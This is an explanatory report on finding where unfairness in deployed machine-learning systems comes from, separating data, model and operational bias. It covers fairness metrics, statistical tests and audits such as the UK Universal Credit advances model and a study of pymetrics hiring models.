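# Data bias, model bias and operational bias: finding where unfairness in a deployed AI system comes from

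## The three layers and the measures used to compare groups

Bias in artificial intelligence is the tendency of an AI system to treat some groups of people systematically differently from others, usually to somebody's disadvantage. Most of the systems discussed here use machine learning. Developers gather records of past cases, each with a recorded answer (the label), and fit a model that predicts the answer for new cases. Banks, hospitals, employers and welfare offices use the predictions to decide whom to lend to, treat, interview or investigate. A disparity is a measured difference between groups in errors, decisions or outcomes. It may or may not be unfair, and its cause may lie in the records, in the developers' choices, or in what happened after deployment.

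A hypothetical insurer uses a model to score household claims for fraud. Claims that score above a threshold go to an investigator, which delays payment by weeks. An audit finds that the system flags 10% of honest claims from customers in group A and 22.5% of honest claims from customers in group B. This difference could have arisen in at least three quite different ways.

Perhaps the insurer's investigators spent years checking group B's claims more closely than group A's. They found and recorded a larger share of group B's fraud, so the model trained on their files overestimates the risk of claims like group B's. Or perhaps the files are sound but held few confirmed frauds, so the developers trained the model to predict whether a customer had amended the claim after filing it, which is more common. Many people in group B fill in the form in their second language, and they amend more claims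 for innocent reasons. Or perhaps the data and the model are fine and the gap was small at launch. Then the claims department, worried about a run of telephone frauds, lowered the threshold for phone claims, and group B makes more of its claims by phone.

The audit figures are identical, but the repairs are very different. Collecting more files of the same kind would not correct the uneven checking, because the new files would reflect it too. The amended-claims model has to be retrained to predict something else. The phone threshold can be fixed by changing a setting, without new data or a new model, and retraining would leave the gap in place.

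*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) describes two hypothetical cases in which adding data about women has different results. A medical researcher finds that her heart-attack model misses more cases in women, and the model improves when she adds records of women who had heart attacks. Her co-worker has a hiring model that rates women as less suitable than men, and adding many more women to the data changes nothing. More data helped the medical model because its original data included too few women, but the hiring model's labels were human ratings of applicants, and the added ratings came from the same source and carried the same prejudice.

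### What belongs to each layer

Data bias is a disparity that comes from who is in the training data, what the data record about those people, and how the cases are labelled. Model bias is a disparity that developers add through their choices in working with a given set of data. Those choices include the target (the quantity the model predicts), the features (the facts about each case that it uses), the type of model, the training objective and the tests. Operational bias is a disparity that appears or grows when the system is in use. It can come from changed conditions, the operator's settings, users' behaviour, or feedback, in which the system's outputs affect the data later used to judge or retrain it.

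Two items are hard to assign to one layer. The first is the target, which this report places in the model layer because a developer can often change it without anyone collecting new records. The insurer's records of amended claims, for example, were accurate, but the developers wrongly treated an amendment as a sign of fraud. Other authors place this kind of error on the data side. Suresh and Guttag classify a badly chosen proxy as "measurement bias". Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, propose the term "specification bias" for the choice of a system's inputs and outputs, and place it in data generation.

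The threshold is a model choice if the provider, the organisation that builds or supplies the system, fixes it before delivery. It is an operational choice if the deployer, the organisation that uses the system on people, sets or changes it. Suresh and Guttag describe the threshold as a processing step after training and before deployment. That description fits a system whose provider fixes the threshold, but it misdirects the search for the source of unfairness when the deployer can change it.

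Thresholds also show how the layers can interact. Hellström and colleagues describe a bank's system that approves a loan only if the model is sufficiently confident in its decision to approve. A model is usually less confident about groups on which it has less data, so using the same threshold for everybody can reject more of their applicants. The shortage of data and the hand-chosen threshold jointly produce that gap, and it is harder to work out how much each contributes than to identify them as causes.

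### Earlier ways of dividing bias

Researchers were sorting bias by where it enters a system before modern machine learning. In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum examined existing computer systems and identified three categories. Preexisting bias comes from social institutions and attitudes, and enters the system through the people who commission or build it. Technical bias comes from technical constraints and design decisions. Emergent bias appears only when the finished design is in use, for instance because its users are no longer the people its designers had in mind.

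Suresh and Guttag cut the process more finely, into seven sources of harm. Three of them arise mainly while people are producing data:

- Historical bias is present even in perfect records, if the world they record is itself unequal. Models that represent words as numbers, trained on ordinary text, tie "nurse" to women and "engineer" to men.
- Representation bias comes from having too few examples of some people. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled images, came from the United States, against 1% from China and 2.1% from India, and models trained on it do worse on some pictures from Pakistan and India.
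- Measurement bias comes from recorded quantities that stand in poorly for what people care about, or that somebody measured differently for different groups. If managers inspect one factory more often than another, its workers will appear to make more errors.

Another three biases arise while developers build and test the model. Aggregation bias comes from fitting one model to groups for whom the same signal means different things. For example, a general tool for analysing tweets misread posts by gang-involved young people in Chicago, in which some phrases that seemed aggressive were a local rapper's lyrics. Learning bias comes from training choices that widen gaps already in the data. Shrinking a model to save computing power can do this, because a model with limited capacity retains information about common cases and loses it about rare ones. Evaluation bias comes from unrepresentative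 tests. Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of two common face-image benchmarks, so a product could score well on either while performing badly for those women.

The remaining source, deployment bias, is a mismatch between the problem a model was built for and how people use it. For example, courts have used scores meant to predict reoffending to help set the length of sentences. Six of the seven sources arise before launch, which is a little odd because it leaves one category to cover nearly everything that goes wrong afterwards.

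Mehrabi and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning*, describe a feedback loop. A model's decisions produce outcomes that affect what data people collect next, and the next model learns from those data. They therefore assign each type of bias to a link in the loop: data to algorithm, algorithm to user, or user to data. They also warn that the types are intertwined. *A survey on bias in machine learning research* (2023) adds two links: data to user, as when an analyst mistakes a correlation for a cause, and user to user, as when a person presents skewed results to others. Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide*, find that researchers often sort bias by when it arises, into data bias during collection, algorithm bias during development and user-interaction bias during implementation. These categories closely match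 data, model and operational bias.

ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), a technical report from the two main international standards organisations, divides the sources of bias differently, into human cognitive bias, data bias and bias from engineering decisions. Human cognitive bias contributes to the other two. The report has no category for bias that arises when a system is in use, although it lists automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine's suggestion, among the cognitive biases.

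*Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes systemic, statistical and human bias. Systemic bias comes from the ordinary rules and practices of institutions and can occur without anyone being prejudiced. Statistical bias comes from unrepresentative samples and from errors in processing and modelling. Human bias comes from mental shortcuts taken by the people who build a system and those who read its output. NIST presented the final version's greater emphasis on factors beyond data and algorithms as the main change from the draft. Each of these three kinds of cause can operate at any stage, so each can produce bias in any of the three layers.

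Two practical guides come closer to the three layers. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for British civil servants, has separate headings for fairness in data, in model design and development, and in system implementation, and others for the choice of application, the metrics and the wider setting. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) has a category called "usage bias", which covers systems that people misuse and interfaces too opaque to use responsibly. The table gives the nearest equivalents, some of them rough.

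| Taxonomy | Data bias | Model bias | Operational bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and Nissenbaum | Preexisting | Technical | Emergent |
| Suresh and Guttag | Historical, representation, most of measurement | Aggregation, learning, evaluation, choice of a stand-in target | Deployment |
| Mehrabi and colleagues | Data to algorithm; labelling by users | Algorithm to user | User to data, after launch |
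| Barr and colleagues | Data | Algorithm | User interaction |
| ISO/IEC | Data | Engineering decisions | No separate group; automation bias comes under human cognitive bias |
| Schwartz and colleagues | Systemic, statistical | Statistical, human | Human, systemic |
| Leslie and colleagues | Data fairness | Model design and development fairness | System implementation fairness |
| Maghool and Ceravolo | Social, data representation | Measurement and decision | Usage |

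The right-hand column has the least settled vocabulary. "Operational bias" is not a standard label, and "deployment", "usage", "user interaction" or "emergent" bias are better terms for searching the literature. "Model bias" is widely used, but with different meanings. Hellström and colleagues use "bias of the model" for discriminatory output from the finished model, whatever produced it. On that usage, all three of the insurer's histories could be called model bias, and the term no longer helps to identify the cause. ISO/IEC instead lists "model bias" as one of several items under engineering decisions. Barr and colleagues take that item to mean a model that fits the typical members of a population because its training minimises average error.

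### Counting errors group by group

The audit of the insurer compared one kind of error. A fuller comparison starts from a confusion matrix, which sorts cases by what the system did and what was true. Suppose the insurer somehow learns the truth about 1,000 claims from each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent, flagged | 60 | 120 |
| Fraudulent, not flagged | 40 | 80 |
| Honest, flagged | 90 | 180 |
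| Honest, not flagged | 810 | 620 |
| Selection rate | 15% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 22.5% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |
| False discovery rate | 60% | 60% |

The selection rate is the share of all claims that the system flags. The false positive rate is the share of honest claims that it flags (90 of 900 in group A), and the false negative rate is the share of fraudulent claims that it misses (40 of 100). The false discovery rate is the share of flagged claims that are honest (90 of 150). False positive and false discovery rates are easy to confuse because both count honest, flagged claims, but they divide that count by different totals. The false positive rate matters to honest customers because it is their chance of being investigated, and the false discovery rate matters to investigators because it is the chance that a flag is wrong.

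Several fairness criteria require one or two of these rates to be equal across groups. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, predictive equality requires equal false positive rates, equality of opportunity requires equal false negative rates, and equalized odds requires both error rates to be equal.

US employment regulators apply a looser version to selection rates. Schwartz and colleagues report that regulators generally treat a rate below four-fifths of the most-selected group's as evidence of adverse impact. The rule does not govern insurers, but it can be applied to the figures in the table. The system clears 85% of group A's claims and 70% of group B's without investigation, a ratio of 0.82, which passes. If we compare the flag rates instead, group A's rate (15%) is half of group B's (30%).

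A model is calibrated if its scores match the actual rates of fraud, so that about 30% of the claims it scores at 30% are fraudulent. It is calibrated for each group if this holds within group A and group B separately.

### Why the measures cannot all be equal

In the table, the system misses the same share of fraud in both groups, and the same share of its flags is wrong in both. But honest customers in group B are more than twice as likely to be investigated as those in group A. Fraud makes up 10% of group A's claims and 20% of group B's, and that difference is enough to produce the gap.

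Write p for the true rate of fraud in a group. Per claim, the system correctly flags a share p × (1 − false negative rate) and wrongly flags a share (1 − p) × false positive rate. Dividing the wrong flags by the correct ones gives the false discovery rate over one minus itself. Rearranged, that becomes:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × (1 − FNR)

where FDR and FNR are the false discovery and false negative rates. For group A this gives 1/9 × 1.5 × 0.6, or 10%. For group B it gives 1/4 × 1.5 × 0.6, or 22.5%. If p differs and the other two rates are equal, the false positive rates have to differ. The exceptions are extreme: a system that never flags an honest claim, or one that never catches a fraudulent one.

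The insurer can close the gap between the groups on one measure, but a gap then appears on another. If it found a way to bring group B's false positive rate down to 10% while still catching 120 of the group's 200 frauds, it would wrongly flag 80 honest claims. Then 40% of group B's flags would be wrong, compared with 60% of group A's. If it instead flagged 150 claims in each group, with 60% of the flags wrong in both, it would catch 60 frauds in each. It would then miss 70% of the fraud in group B, compared with 40% in group A.

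A calibrated model can also have very different error rates in the two groups. Suppose a model gives only two scores, 30% and 5%, and both are exactly right in both groups. To match each group's true fraud rate, it must give the higher score to 200 of group A's claims and 600 of group B's. If the insurer investigates every claim with the higher score, it flags 140 of the 900 honest claims in group A (about 16%) and 420 of the 800 in group B (52.5%). It also misses 40% of the fraud in group A and 10% in group B.

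So somebody has to choose which measure matters for the decision at hand, and a report that a system is "biased" or "fair" is incomplete without the measure used. Barr and colleagues likewise conclude that a system cannot always meet several fairness criteria at once, and they want developers to state openly which they chose. Their leading example is COMPAS, a tool used in parts of the United States to predict whether offenders will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that African American offenders were twice as likely as white offenders to receive a high-risk label and then not reoffend. Several later papers rejected the charge of bias.

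COMPAS also shows a weakness in the arithmetic above, which assumed that the insurer knew the true outcomes. There is no record of all crimes, only of arrests. Suresh and Guttag point out that police watch minority communities more closely, so the relationship between arrests and actual offending is different there. A difference in "true rates" between groups may be partly a difference in policing, and this distortion affects every rate computed from arrest records.

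### Unfair disparity and systematic error

Statisticians, who used the word "bias" first, call an estimate biased if it is off in a consistent direction, as opposed to having random errors, which cancel out on average. ISO/IEC has a separate term for this, "statistical bias", and defines bias in general as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups".

Either can occur without the other. The two-score model has no statistical bias in either group, yet it sends honest customers in group B to an investigator more than three times as often as those in the other group. A model that puts every claim's risk five points too high is statistically biased, but the insurer can raise its threshold by five points and flag the same claims as an accurate model would.

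Machine-learning researchers also use "bias" to mean a learning method's preference for some formulas over others. Infinitely many formulas fit any set of past cases, and most would be useless on new ones, so a method needs this preference and it shouldn't be removed. Hellström and colleagues trace this use of the word to a 1980 paper by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell.

Friedman and Nissenbaum reserved "bias" for discrimination that is both systematic and unfair. ISO/IEC separates the two conditions. In its examples, a university that hires mostly people with the relevant qualifications is biased towards them but can be fair, while a policy of rejecting every candidate treats everybody alike but is unfair to the qualified ones. The terms data bias, model bias and operational bias likewise identify only where a disparity came from. Judging the disparity unfair needs a separate argument,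 which depends on what the system is used for. For example, sorting people by age may be unacceptable when deciding on job applications but necessary when choosing a medical treatment.

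## Confirming the disparity and finding where it first appears

Before looking for the cause of a disparity, an investigator needs to establish that it exists, using a measure that matches the harm. If wrong flags delay honest customers' payments, the measure to compare is the false positive rate, and if missed diagnoses leave patients untreated, it is the false negative rate. If a system hands out something people want, such as job interviews, and nobody knows who really deserved one, selection rates may be the only measure available. The investigator should choose the measure before seeing the results, because an organisation that wants its system to look equal, or a critic who wants it to look unequal, can usually find a measure that gives that result.

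### Ruling out chance

Suppose an auditor draws 100 honest claims from each of the insurer's two groups and finds that the system flagged 12 of group B's and 8 of group A's. The gap is 4 percentage points. Another draw would have given somewhat different counts, and the usual 95% margin for the gap between two rates is:

margin = 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases behind them. Here that is 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88/100 + 0.08 × 0.92/100), or about 8 points either way. The true gap could plausibly be anything from 12 points against group B to 4 points in its favour, so the auditor has not yet confirmed a disparity. With the same rates in 1,000 claims per group, the margin shrinks to 2.6 points and the gap is clear. An auditor who wants an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size needs nearly 900 honest claims from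 each group.

Only cases in a measure's denominator count towards its sample size. An audit of 10,000 claims may include just 40 fraudulent claims from a small group, in which case that group's false negative rate is calculated from only those 40.

Fixed cut-offs such as the four-fifths rule ignore sample size. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, replace them with a test that takes it into account. For large groups they use a margin much like the one above. For small groups they start by treating all combinations of rates as equally likely, update on the observed counts, and simulate many possible values of the gap. If the middle 95% of those values excludes zero, they count the gap as real. Some groups are too small for any result to pass the test. For example, if a system rejects 90% of people overall, the test can't detect a disadvantage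 in a group of fewer than 35, even if every member is rejected.

The problem is worst for combinations of characteristics, because each combination contains few people. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models, measured the widest gaps between groups defined by such combinations, and the largest gap was for race combined with insurance type. But the smallest of these groups had 30 to 45 patients, and the auditors had not planned a significance test for them, so they reported the gaps without claiming them as findings.

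A gap that fails the test is unresolved and may still be real. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends publishing the raw gap, its interval, the group's size and the smallest gap the audit could have detected. For groups too small to test, it uses other evidence, such as the features the system uses and the organisation's documented practice. In *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, Fan and Wang (2026) describe four possible responses, which are to fix the system, collect more data, keep monitoring, or do nothing for now. The choice depends on the evidence and the consequences of a mistake. In their simulations, weighing the evidence this way reduced the average loss from decisions by 19% compared with acting on the size of the gap alone.

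### Measuring the gap at each stage

A gap in final outcomes may have begun anywhere between the training labels and the last human decision, so measuring it at each stage narrows down where it began.

| Point | What to compare between groups | If the gap first appears here, examine |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Recorded answers, against a fresh check of a random sample | How people collected and labelled the data |
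| Scores | Scores of people whose true outcome was the same | Target, features and training |
| Flags | Error rates once the threshold applies | The threshold and who set it |
| Human decisions | The share of wrong flags that staff uphold | Review practice and the information staff see |
| Final outcomes | Refusals, penalties and delays, after any appeal | Appeals and later procedures |

In a hypothetical example, a model screens 1,000 innocent people in each of two groups and wrongly flags 100 in each, a false positive rate of 10% for both. Staff then review the flags and dismiss 60 in the first group but only 20 in the second. That leaves 40 innocent people facing a penalty in the first group and 80 in the second, or 4% against 8%. The 4-point gap has a margin of error of about 2 points, so chance is a poor explanation. The gap first appears in the staff review, since the model's false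 positive rates were equal.

The final rate is the product of the rates at the two stages, which is 10% × 40% in the first group and 10% × 80% in the second. Disparities at the two stages can therefore offset each other. If a model wrongly flags one group twice as often and staff uphold that group's wrong flags half as often, the final rates match even though both stages are unequal.

The stage where a gap first appears is a good place to start looking, but the cause may be in an earlier stage. Staff may have dismissed more of the first group's flags because those flags were more obviously mistaken, in which case the model is part of the problem. Labels need particular care because faulty ones distort every later row of the table, as arrest records do for COMPAS.

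The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to pick out possibly fraudulent requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Staff review each request the model refers, then approve or decline it. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compares groups at both referral and staff decision, using requests from April 2024 to March 2025. The figures below are ratios to a comparison group, so 1 means parity.

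| Group and comparison group | Model's referral rate | Share of referrals staff confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals (UK nationals) | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Aged 16–24 (aged 35–44) | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55–65 (aged 35–44) | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| People reporting an illness (others) | 0.37 | 0.55 |

DWP tested each ratio for statistical significance and for size, calling a ratio "notable" if it fell outside 0.80 to 1.25. Both tests are useful because a very large sample makes even trivial gaps statistically significant. All the ratios in the table except the 0.97 are statistically significant.

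The model referred people aged 55 to 65 almost three times as often as the comparison group, and staff confirmed a much smaller share of those referrals. DWP took this mismatch as a sign that the model was underperforming and decided to retrain it. The result for non-UK nationals is harder to interpret. A referral was about as likely to be right for them as for UK nationals, but because the model referred them more than twice as often, they had more than twice as many wrong referrals per request. In terms of time, the harm from each check was modest, with a median delay of one day for requests that staff went on to approve.

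"Confirmed" here means only that staff declined the payment, so lenient or harsh reviewing would distort the figures. DWP guards against this by withholding the risk score from reviewers and mixing in a random sample of low-risk requests. But its published ratios for confirmed fraud cover only the requests the model referred, so they don't show how much fraud the model missed in each group.

In August 2026 the IMA, a watchdog for EU citizens' rights in the UK, closed its own inquiry into the model without further action. According to its report, *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), DWP had shown it that nationality was not a risk factor in the model. This doesn't explain the 2.27, because the model's inputs can still vary with nationality.

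### How pooled results hid gaps in hiring

Averaging over many different decisions can also hide a disparity. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, screened all the applications. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database, and the model recommended applicants who scored above 0.5.

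Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio, between the Black and white rates, is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reported that the models passed on pooled figures.

Bommasani and colleagues then separately tested each position for which at least 30 applicants had stated their race. They counted a position as disadvantaging a group if it failed the four-fifths rule and the difference was statistically significant. By that standard, 10.6% of positions disadvantaged Black applicants, and these positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. The 5.3% of positions that disadvantaged Asian applicants received 14.7% of all applications from Asian applicants. Recommending both groups at the rate of the most often recommended group would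 have advanced about 40,800 more applications.

These percentages account for the number of tests. Testing hundreds of positions at the 95% level will produce some "significant" gaps by chance, so the researchers applied a standard correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the positions they report. Without it, the figures would have been 17.6% and 8.5%.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, explains how pooling results can mask a disparity, using an imaginary tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rejects them for finance jobs. Suppose the tool recommends 80% of Black and 60% of white applicants for warehouse jobs, and 30% and 50% for finance jobs. If each group splits its applications evenly between the two, the pooled rate is 55% for both groups, but the ratio of Black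 to white recommendation rates in finance is 0.6. (The summary also says that 26% of Black applicants applied to positions that disadvantaged them. In the paper, 26% is the share of their applications, and the share of applicants is 30.7%.) Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that the same cancelling can occur inside a single model when one feature favours a group and another counts against it.

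Looking at one position at a time also misses applicants who are rejected everywhere they apply. Among people who applied to ten positions, the models rejected 4% from all ten, more than would happen if each decision were independent. In an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US firms, total rejection was about as common as it would be if the firms had decided independently. Pymetrics stored game results and reused them for up to 330 days, so decisions at several employers could be based on the same results, though the applicant may think of them as separate chances.

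The study found the racial gap in the models' recommendations, before any recruiter acted on them. The researchers don't yet know the cause (Stanford University, 2026). They had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted performance, and they could not see how pymetrics developed each model. The company says it tries to remove bias from every model it produces. The applicants may have differed from the people pymetrics used to check its models, but the researchers could not test that.

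### What results split by group can and cannot show

Disaggregated evaluation, the practice of reporting results group by group, shows whether a gap exists, how large it is and whom it affects. It is much weaker evidence that somebody built the model badly. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model, which gives everybody exactly the right probability based on the recorded facts, will generally perform unequally across groups if the groups differ.

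Their main argument assumes that accurate prediction for every group serves fairness, and that the data are a representative and unbiased record of the people the system will meet. They then distinguish several ways in which the data could have arisen. In medicine, for example:

- One group has more risk factors, but the same risk factors mean the same risk for everyone.
- The same recorded facts mean different risks in the two groups, because of something nobody recorded.
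- A disease is more common in one group, but looks the same in everyone who has it.
- The disease is equally common in both, but looks different.

The fair comparison depends on which of these four situations holds. Suppose the insurer's model makes errors on 4% of simple claims and 20% of complex ones in both groups. A quarter of group A's claims are complex and half of group B's are, so the overall error rates are 8% and 12%. Pfohl and colleagues' method reweights the whole population to match a group's mix of cases, then compares that group with the reweighted average. Here the 4-point gap disappears, because the mix of claims accounts for all of it. Matching on recorded facts in this way works in the first situation. In the third, if the model is not told who belongs to which group, the comparison has to match people on their true outcome instead. In the second and fourth, neither kind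 of matching is enough.

In a test on US census data, recorded facts about people explained racial gaps in a model's performance fairly well when it predicted income, but much less well when it predicted enrolment in public health insurance. Giving the insurance model people's race also improved its predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that the same facts were related to enrolment differently in different groups.

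A gap that disappears after matching may still be the developers' fault. For example, the model may do badly on complex claims because they trained it on too few of them, when a better model would make errors on only 8%. The matched comparison would still show no gap, as Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge. Matching can also hide unfairness if the matched variable is itself a product of unfair treatment, such as a customer's number of past investigations.

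The assumption about representative data matters even more. If the insurer knows the truth only about claims it investigated, and its investigators chose those partly by group and partly because they looked fraudulent, both the raw and the matched comparisons can mislead. No calculation on those files alone will reveal the problem, so the auditor has to know, or assume, how claims got into them.

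### When nobody recorded group membership

All these comparisons require knowing who belongs to which group, and organisations often don't, sometimes because privacy law restricts collecting the information. The simplest remedy is to ask, but many people will not answer. In the hiring data, 62% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four racial groups in the study. Bommasani and colleagues used only the answers they had, and expect they undercounted the affected positions because many positions had too few answers to test.

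DWP analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of people have supplied it, because those who answer may differ from those who don't. Among the claimants its model referred, too few had answered its voluntary equality questions to meet that threshold. It therefore assessed only one legally protected characteristic, age, which it could calculate from dates of birth. Peter Schofield, the department's permanent secretary, has told Parliament that it is encouraging more claimants to answer.

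A national statistics office can sometimes supply the missing information without identifying anyone. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student-finance agency DUO scored students for possible misuse of grants, using their type of education, age and distance from their parents' home. Earlier evidence of bias against students with a migration background had relied on surnames. When Statistics Netherlands gave the foundation Algorithm Audit group totals, the disparity turned out to be larger than people had thought, according to the university newspaper Ad Valvas.

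If no such figures exist, software can search for groups that nobody specified in advance. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) re-examined the DUO system in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, using a tool that repeatedly splits cases into clusters wherever the chosen measure varies most. The tool then tests the most extreme cluster on data held back from the search, to check whether the difference arose by chance. The cluster with the most high-risk scores contained more vocational students, more students who lived near their parents, and more aged 15–18 or 25–50.

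This matched the groups that the official statistics had shown to be worse off, but the test was fairly easy. The tool searched the same three characteristics that DUO's rules used, so it was bound to find the students those rules scored highest. Linking those students to migration background still required the totals from Statistics Netherlands. Holstege and colleagues present the tool as a starting point for human experts, who have to work out who is in a cluster and whether the difference in treatment is justified.

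## Checking the training data

If a gap is already present in a model's labels or scores, the next step is to examine the training data. The records may accurately describe an unequal world. They may include little or no data on some groups, or be less accurate for one group than for another. Or the organisation may know outcomes only for the people it chose to investigate, hire or lend to. Each of these causes produces different evidence.

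### Accurate records of an unequal world

Suppose a city built flood defences in group A's neighbourhoods and neglected group B's. Group B's households then actually suffer more floods, and an insurer whose model charges them more has predicted their claims correctly. With historical bias like this, the gap in recorded outcomes remains even when the data are accurate, so more records, better labelling and a random sample would all reproduce it.

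An investigator therefore has to rule out the other mechanisms first, then look outside the data for an explanation, such as the city's spending on flood defences. Another reason to leave real differences between the groups until last is that they are the most convenient explanation for an organisation that wants to keep its model.

Whether to correct for historical bias is a question of values. Suresh and Guttag (2019) discuss image searches for "CEO" in an early version of their framework, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*. Women led 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018. Results with 5% women would have been accurate but could have reinforced a stereotype, and Google chose to show more women.

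### Missing or thinly covered groups

Representation bias often comes from how people collected the data. Suresh and Guttag point out that data from smartphone apps miss many older and poorer people. Medical records may cover only the patients whom doctors thought ill enough to test. Data can also come from the wrong place or time. Records of people in Boston may not represent people in Indianapolis, or even the people living in Boston thirty years later.

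A representative sample can still contain too few records from a small group. If a group makes up 5% of the population, 2,000 representative records include only about 100 of its members. A sign of this problem is a higher error rate among people who have few similar cases in the training data. Comparing the data's coverage with the population the system serves tests for it.

### Less accurate measurements or labels

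Measurement bias affects the facts recorded about people. For example, a camera set up for light skin may underexpose dark skin, so the photographs hold less detail about some faces. Label bias affects the answers a model learns to predict, such as the prejudiced ratings of job applicants in the hiring model that more data did not improve. Ho and Beyan (2020) report in *Biases in Data Science Lifecycle* that COMPAS used a person's own arrests and those of family members as stand-ins for criminality. Uneven policing can therefore distort the model's inputs as well as the measured outcomes.

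The trace is a set of records that disagree with a careful second measurement more often for one group, usually in the same direction.

### Outcomes known only for some people

An insurer that checks one group's claims more closely has a selective labels problem. It learns whether a claim was fraudulent only if somebody investigates it, and its files may list every other claim as honest.

Suppose groups A and B each make 1,000 claims, and 5% of the claims in each group are fraudulent. The insurer investigates a random 10% of group A's claims and a random 20% of group B's, and every investigation reaches the right answer. On average, the results look like this:

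| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Actual frauds | 50 | 50 |
| Claims investigated | 100 | 200 |
| Frauds on record | 5 | 10 |
| Recorded fraud rate | 0.5% | 1% |
| Frauds on record ÷ investigation rate | 50 | 50 |

A model trained on these files would treat group B's claims as twice as risky as group A's. This bias shows up as a recorded fraud rate that rises and falls with the investigation rate across groups, offices or years. Dividing each group's recorded fraud count by its investigation rate corrects the totals, because each investigated claim represents ten claims in group A and five in group B.

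This correction fails if investigations are not random within a group. Suppose 200 of group B's claims came by phone and 800 online, with 30 frauds among the phone claims and 20 among the online ones. The investigators distrust phone claims, so they check 160 of those and 40 online claims. They find 24 fraudulent phone claims and 1 fraudulent online claim. They have investigated 20% of the group, but dividing 25 by 0.20 gives 125 frauds, when there were 50.

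An auditor who knows about the preference for phone claims can correct each channel separately:

24/0.80 + 1/0.05 = 30 + 20 = 50

This works only if claims were chosen for investigation at random within each channel and every kind of claim had some chance of being chosen. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) show in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that, under the general form of these conditions, an auditor can work out the best available trade-offs between accuracy and fairness from incomplete labels.

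But investigators may choose claims based on something that is not in the files, such as a hesitant voice on the phone. Weighting by recorded facts may then give the wrong total. If the auditor assumes nothing about how the investigators chose, the auditor knows only that 25 claims were fraudulent, 175 were honest and the other 800 could be either, so group B's true fraud rate could be anywhere from 2.5% to 82.5%.

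Even with ranges this wide, Liu and colleagues can improve on some existing models. Their replacement makes fewer errors in both groups without widening the gap in selection rates, whatever the missing answers are.

If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court. Banks likewise don't learn whether the applicants they reject would have repaid their loans. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes research on lending in which tests on approved applicants gave a misleading picture of a model's accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

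*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but are hidden from outcomes that never occur. Somebody could still uncover an uninvestigated fraud, but a rejected applicant has no loan to repay. One way to fill the gaps is to train a second model to predict the missing outcomes. But that model learns from the people who were accepted, so its predictions can be wrong if the rejected differed from them in ways nobody recorded. An auditor can still compare selection rates, because they don't depend on outcomes.

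### Four tests, from cheapest to most expensive

**Comparing coverage with the population served.** The auditor divides each group's share of the training records by its share of the people the system will be used on. A group that makes up 20% of customers and 8% of records has a ratio of 0.4. The auditor also counts each group's records by outcome, because a group can have thousands of records and only a dozen confirmed frauds. The test takes little effort if the organisation knows which group each person belongs to.

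Counting the records from each group does not reveal differences in their quality. BUPT-Balancedface, a collection of face photographs, contains equal numbers of Caucasian, Indian, Asian and African faces. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that later analysis found the Asian and Indian faces consistently appeared larger in the pictures.

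In **blind relabeling**, experts re-examine a random sample of cases without seeing the original label, the model's score or, as far as possible, the person's group. Suppose they recheck 400 investigated claims from each group, and the files list 40 frauds in each. In group A they clear 2 of the 40 and find 2 that the original investigators missed, so the total stays at 40. In group B they clear 14 and find 2, which leaves 28. Both groups had a fraud rate of 10% in the files, but group B's actual rate was 7%, and 35% of its fraud labels were wrong.

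The main drawback is the amount of expert time required. The experts work from the same files as the original labellers, so they can't recover evidence that nobody collected, and they may share the labellers' prejudices. Names and addresses in a file can also reveal which group the person belongs to.

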